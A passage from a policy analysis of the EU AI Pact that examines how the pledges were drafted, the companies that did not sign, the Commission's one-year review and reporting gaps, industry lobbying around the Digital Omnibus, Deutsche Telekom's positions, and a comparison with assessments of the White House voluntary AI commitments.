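The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reportedly said that the pledges became weaker during drafting. His news report from the time, *EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules* (Bertuzzi, 2024), is about a delay instead. He wrote on 8 July 2024 that the Commission had postponed workshops on a first draft from the summer to the autumn, with no set timeline, because of more urgent matters.

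Two weeks later the Commission published a draft after all, gave organisations until 21 August to comment, and planned a workshop for 4 September, three weeks before the signing. Privacy World's *The EU Commission's Draft AI Pact* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes a draft with the same structure and three core commitments as the final text. According to another law firm's summary, Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2024), the optional pledges covered risk assessment, data quality, transparency and human oversight. The final version covers all four subjects.

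The scope of the pledges may even have grown. Kroet (2024) reported in *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law* on 1 August that the Commission would ask companies for feedback on "a new draft with a broader scope of commitments".

The Commission does not appear to have dropped any major subject after July, but it could still have softened the wording. A phrase such as "to the extent feasible" greatly changes what a company has committed to do, but would not appear in a short summary. The Commission could also have changed the first draft that Bertuzzi mentioned before July.

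The case that the Commission scaled back its supervision of the pledges is stronger. In July 2024, Privacy World listed "templates and monitoring schemes" among the activities planned for the pledges. The European Commission mentions neither in its current description of the Pact, and the pledge text contains only the promise to report. The AI Office may use templates internally. If it also monitors individual companies, it has not published its findings.

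### The companies that stayed out

X, Meta and Apple declined to sign the Pact (Bustamante, 2024, *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact*). Gao and Li, in *Apple, Meta yet to sign on EU's AI Pact*, add TikTok and the AI developers Mistral and Anthropic to the non-signatories, and report concerns that such absences and the Pact's non-binding form would make it less effective. Wood noted that the telecoms equipment maker Ericsson was also missing. Ericsson and Meta had both recently signed an open letter criticising the EU's regulatory decisions on AI as inconsistent.

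Meta said it was focusing on complying with the AI Act and might join later (Stieffatre, *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*). Apple had given no reason for not joining by the time of the signing (AppleInsider, *Apple, Meta ignore EU artificial intelligence regulatory initiative for now*). The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Régnier, urged all companies to sign and expected more to do so, but told the press that "these are private companies and they are entitled to make their own decisions".

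Régnier was right that more companies would sign. The list has grown from about 115 to more than 230, and the telecoms operators KPN, Fastweb and NOS have joined the six that Wood counted at the start. But none of the absent companies named above was on the Commission's list in mid-2026, almost two years after Meta said it might join.

The absence of companies such as Apple and Meta limits what the Pact can achieve across the industry, especially among developers of large AI models. It matters less for judging a company that did sign, since Apple's decision does not change what Deutsche Telekom promised. It also does not show that the absent companies are badly prepared. Meta's explanation is at least plausible, because a company can prepare for the Act without signing the Pact, and the Act applies to it either way.

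### Credit for work the law would require anyway

The Commission offers signatories more "visibility and credibility" for their safeguards. But most of the pledged work will be required by the AI Act or needed to comply with it. A signatory can therefore improve its reputation by starting work it had little choice about doing.

Kroet quotes IBM's head of EU policy, who called the Pact a good idea "considering future compliance efforts", and Cisco's head of EU AI policy, who expected it to help companies understand their obligations. Neither suggested that it would lead companies to do anything beyond what the law would require.

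The AI Act prohibits certain kinds of biometric categorisation and the untargeted scraping of facial images by any company, whether or not it signed the pledges. Some press coverage gives signatories too much credit. Bustamante writes that they will have to prohibit both practices and respect rules on training data and copyright, but the pledges contain none of this.

Still, doing compulsory work early has some value. If an employer checks its recruitment software for discrimination in 2025 instead of 2027, two more years of applicants benefit. It is hard to know, though, whether the employer acted because of the Pact. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of their commitments. In its one-year review, the European Commission says that many participants widened their activities or brought forward their timelines, "often inspired by exchanges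 with peers". This is the best available evidence that the Pact changed anything, but the Commission does not say how many participants did so or give examples.

### The results after one year

The Commission published its review on 15 December 2025. By then the Pact had 3,265 members, more than 230 of which had signed the pledges, and the AI Office had received 105 reports from signatories. The Commission said all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the core pledges and more than half had gone further.

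"Initiated internal processes" is a weak measure because a company that has held a first meeting about how to classify the AI systems it uses counts the same as one that has classified them all. The measure also has no starting date, so a training programme from 2018 would count as much as one that a company set up because of the Pact.

It is also unclear how the Commission knows this about *all* signatories, since fewer than half had sent a report. New companies were joining every week, so some had been signatories for only a few days. The Commission may have relied on the declarations companies submit when they sign, in which case the result mostly repeats what companies said they would do.

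Many of the 125 or more missing reports were not late. Companies report twelve months after joining, according to the review, so a company that signed in March 2025 had until March 2026. But the first group signed in September 2024, so all of its reports were due. Stieffatre counted 115 companies in that group, and Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* reported 116. Even if all 105 reports received came from this group, at least ten were overdue, unless some companies had withdrawn or reported jointly. The Commission did not mention any late reports and wrote only that the remaining ones would follow twelve months after companies joined.

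By early December 2026, almost every company in that count had passed its own twelve-month mark. An updated total would therefore be much better evidence of whether signatories keep their promise to report.

The claim that more than half went further is hard to interpret, because the Commission explains it in two ways. In the review, going further means taking on measures such as human oversight, risk mitigation and transparency about AI-generated content, which correspond to the optional pledges. On its achievements page, the Commission instead lists contributions to a collection of AI literacy practices, support for start-ups and smaller firms, and the adaptation of existing data protection processes. A company could do everything on the second list without making any optional pledge. The Commission had already given the same share at the signing, so the first explanation describes what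 companies promised at the outset rather than what they achieved during the year.

The review is most positive about AI literacy, reporting "strong progress" in the form of awareness campaigns, tailored training and practical guidelines. Literacy had already been a legal duty for ten months by then, so the Pact can account for only part of this progress. The law did not yet apply to the mapping of high-risk systems, and the pledge mattered more there, but the Commission reported only that companies had started.

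### Feedback on a law not yet applied

Signatories also told the AI Office about their difficulties with the AI Act. They asked for standards and guidance to arrive in time, found it hard to see how the Act interacts with other laws, and reported on the cost of compliance. The Commission says this feedback contributed to the Digital Omnibus.

This can be seen as the Pact working as intended. When companies try to follow rules early, they discover problems that lawmakers could not foresee. The complaint about standards was well founded because the standards bodies had missed their deadlines. It would have been odd for the Commission to collect this evidence and then ignore it.

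Companies that had promised to prepare early for the rules helped make the case for postponing and loosening them before most of the rules had applied to anyone. This can also be seen as industry influence. Only companies sign pledges and report on them, so the reports did not include the views of job applicants or employees whom high-risk systems affect. The most awkward example is the AI literacy duty, which the Commission proposed to soften in November 2025, a month before it praised signatories for their strong progress on literacy. Perhaps the Commission was thinking of smaller firms outside the Pact, which may have found the duty harder to meet.

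The Pact was only one of several channels. According to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026), the Commission's plans followed a push by European and American technology companies and by member states. Insurance Journal's *EU Countries, Lawmakers Clinch Provisional Deal on Watered-Down AI Rules* (2026) reported that critics accused Europe of caving in to Big Tech when negotiators reached a provisional deal in May 2026. Marilena Raouna, a minister from Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, defended the deal as a way to reduce companies' recurring administrative costs.

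The EU faced so much pressure from elsewhere that it would probably have changed the Act even without the signatories' feedback. The Commission has not said which amendments the feedback influenced. It could settle much of the question by publishing the feedback, with business secrets removed.

### What Deutsche Telekom asked for

Deutsche Telekom has criticised the AI Act in public, but in its documented statements from 2025 and 2026 it does not ask for a particular amendment. The most direct of these is *AI needs execution* by Ferri Abolhassan (2026), a member of the company's management board and head of its IT services subsidiary, T-Systems. He lists the AI Act among several EU laws that are "creating uncertainty at a time when we actually need speed". He supports high standards for data protection, security, fairness and transparency, and calls for "better regulation" rather than less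 responsibility. The article appeared on 6 May 2026, the day before the provisional deal on the Digital Omnibus, but does not mention the package.

The chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, has concentrated on other subjects:

- In February 2025, Höttges called for more data centres and computing power in Europe, according to Ersen and Kaesebier, in *Deutsche Telekom CEO calls on incoming German government, Europe to invest*.
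- In March 2025, Höttges made a broad plea for deregulation, covered in NBC San Diego's *'What Europe needs is a DOGE,' Deutsche Telekom CEO says* (2025). It included easier mergers between telecoms companies and possible charges for American technology companies that use their networks.
- In April 2026, Höttges spoke at the Hannover Messe trade fair about investment, industrial AI and digital sovereignty. The company's account, Deutsche Telekom's *Progress happens where AI and sovereignty come together*, contains no demand about the AI Act.

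Siemens, a partner in Deutsche Telekom's Munich AI data centre, was much more direct that same month. Its chief executive, Roland Busch, said the Commission's proposed changes were too limited to noticeably ease the burden.

Industry associations made more specific requests. In its *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked the EU to separate the delay of the high-risk rules from the rest of the package and adopt it before the original deadline. Abolhassan sits on Bitkom's main board, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Dr. Ferri Abolhassan* (2026). His seat gives the company a voice in the association but does not show that the company shaped or supported this request.

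The telecoms associations GSMA and Connect Europe welcomed the proposed changes to the literacy duty in a joint paper of December 2025. Connect Europe (2025) also argued that standards must be available at least a year before the high-risk rules apply, because companies cannot begin their internal compliance work without them. This partly conflicts with the Pact, in which companies promise to start such work early. A company can list its recruitment tools without a standard, but it may have to redo detailed technical work once the standard is available.

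Deutsche Telekom also lobbies directly. Its entry in the German lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), describes an intensive dialogue with national and European decision-makers about specific legislative plans. This general description does not include a position on the AI Act.

In 2023 Deutsche Telekom's Höttges and more than 150 other executives signed an open letter against the draft AI Act, according to TelecomTV's *DT and Orange join protest against Europe's planned AI rules*. They objected above all to heavy regulation of the large models behind generative AI and wanted the law to state only broad principles. Orange's chief executive signed too, and both companies joined the Pact in 2024. A company can criticise a law and still prepare to obey it, so a signature on the Pact should not be taken as support for the AI Act as it stands.

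### A comparison with the White House commitments

Nobody has published a company-by-company assessment of the AI Pact, but Wang and colleagues carried one out for a similar scheme. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety, security and trustworthiness of generative AI. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched for answers in what the companies had published up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point on a question only if its documents showed that it had done what the question described.

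The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protects its model weights well may not disclose how, and most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish evidence. Some of the companies mostly do not develop models, so the commitment on weights hardly applied to them. A high score also does not show that the commitments caused the behaviour, since a company may have been doing the same things beforehand.

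The two schemes have a good deal in common, but they differ in ways that affect the comparison:

| | White House commitments | AI Pact |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | More than 230 |
| Subject | Powerful generative AI models | AI systems that companies build or use, especially high-risk ones |
| Penalty | None | None |
| Progress reports | No mechanism | One report after twelve months |
| Duration | Until regulation covers the same issues | Until the relevant parts of the AI Act apply |

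The 53% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many AI Pact pledges companies keep. Deutsche Telekom was not among the 16 companies, and most of what it promised is internal work that would leave less public evidence than a model developer's safety report. Pact signatories also have a stronger reason to follow through, because the EU AI Act already sets deadlines and fines, while no such law supported the White House commitments.

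The study does indicate that a missing signature is a poor guide to how much a company does or discloses. Nine of the 16 companies have also signed the AI Pact, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Apple, which had the lowest score, has not signed, but neither have Meta and Anthropic, which were among the six highest scorers.

Wang and colleagues conclude that commitments should be precise, suited to each company's role and open to public verification. The AI Pact does best on the second point, with separate pledges for developers and deployers. It does poorly on precision, because a governance strategy can contain almost anything. On verification, it goes further than the White House commitments by asking companies for reports, but the public has seen only the Commission's summary of them. The researchers suggest that each company publish a report after six months on what it did to meet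 each commitment. The AI Office could come close to this without changing the pledges by publishing the reports it already has, if the companies agree.
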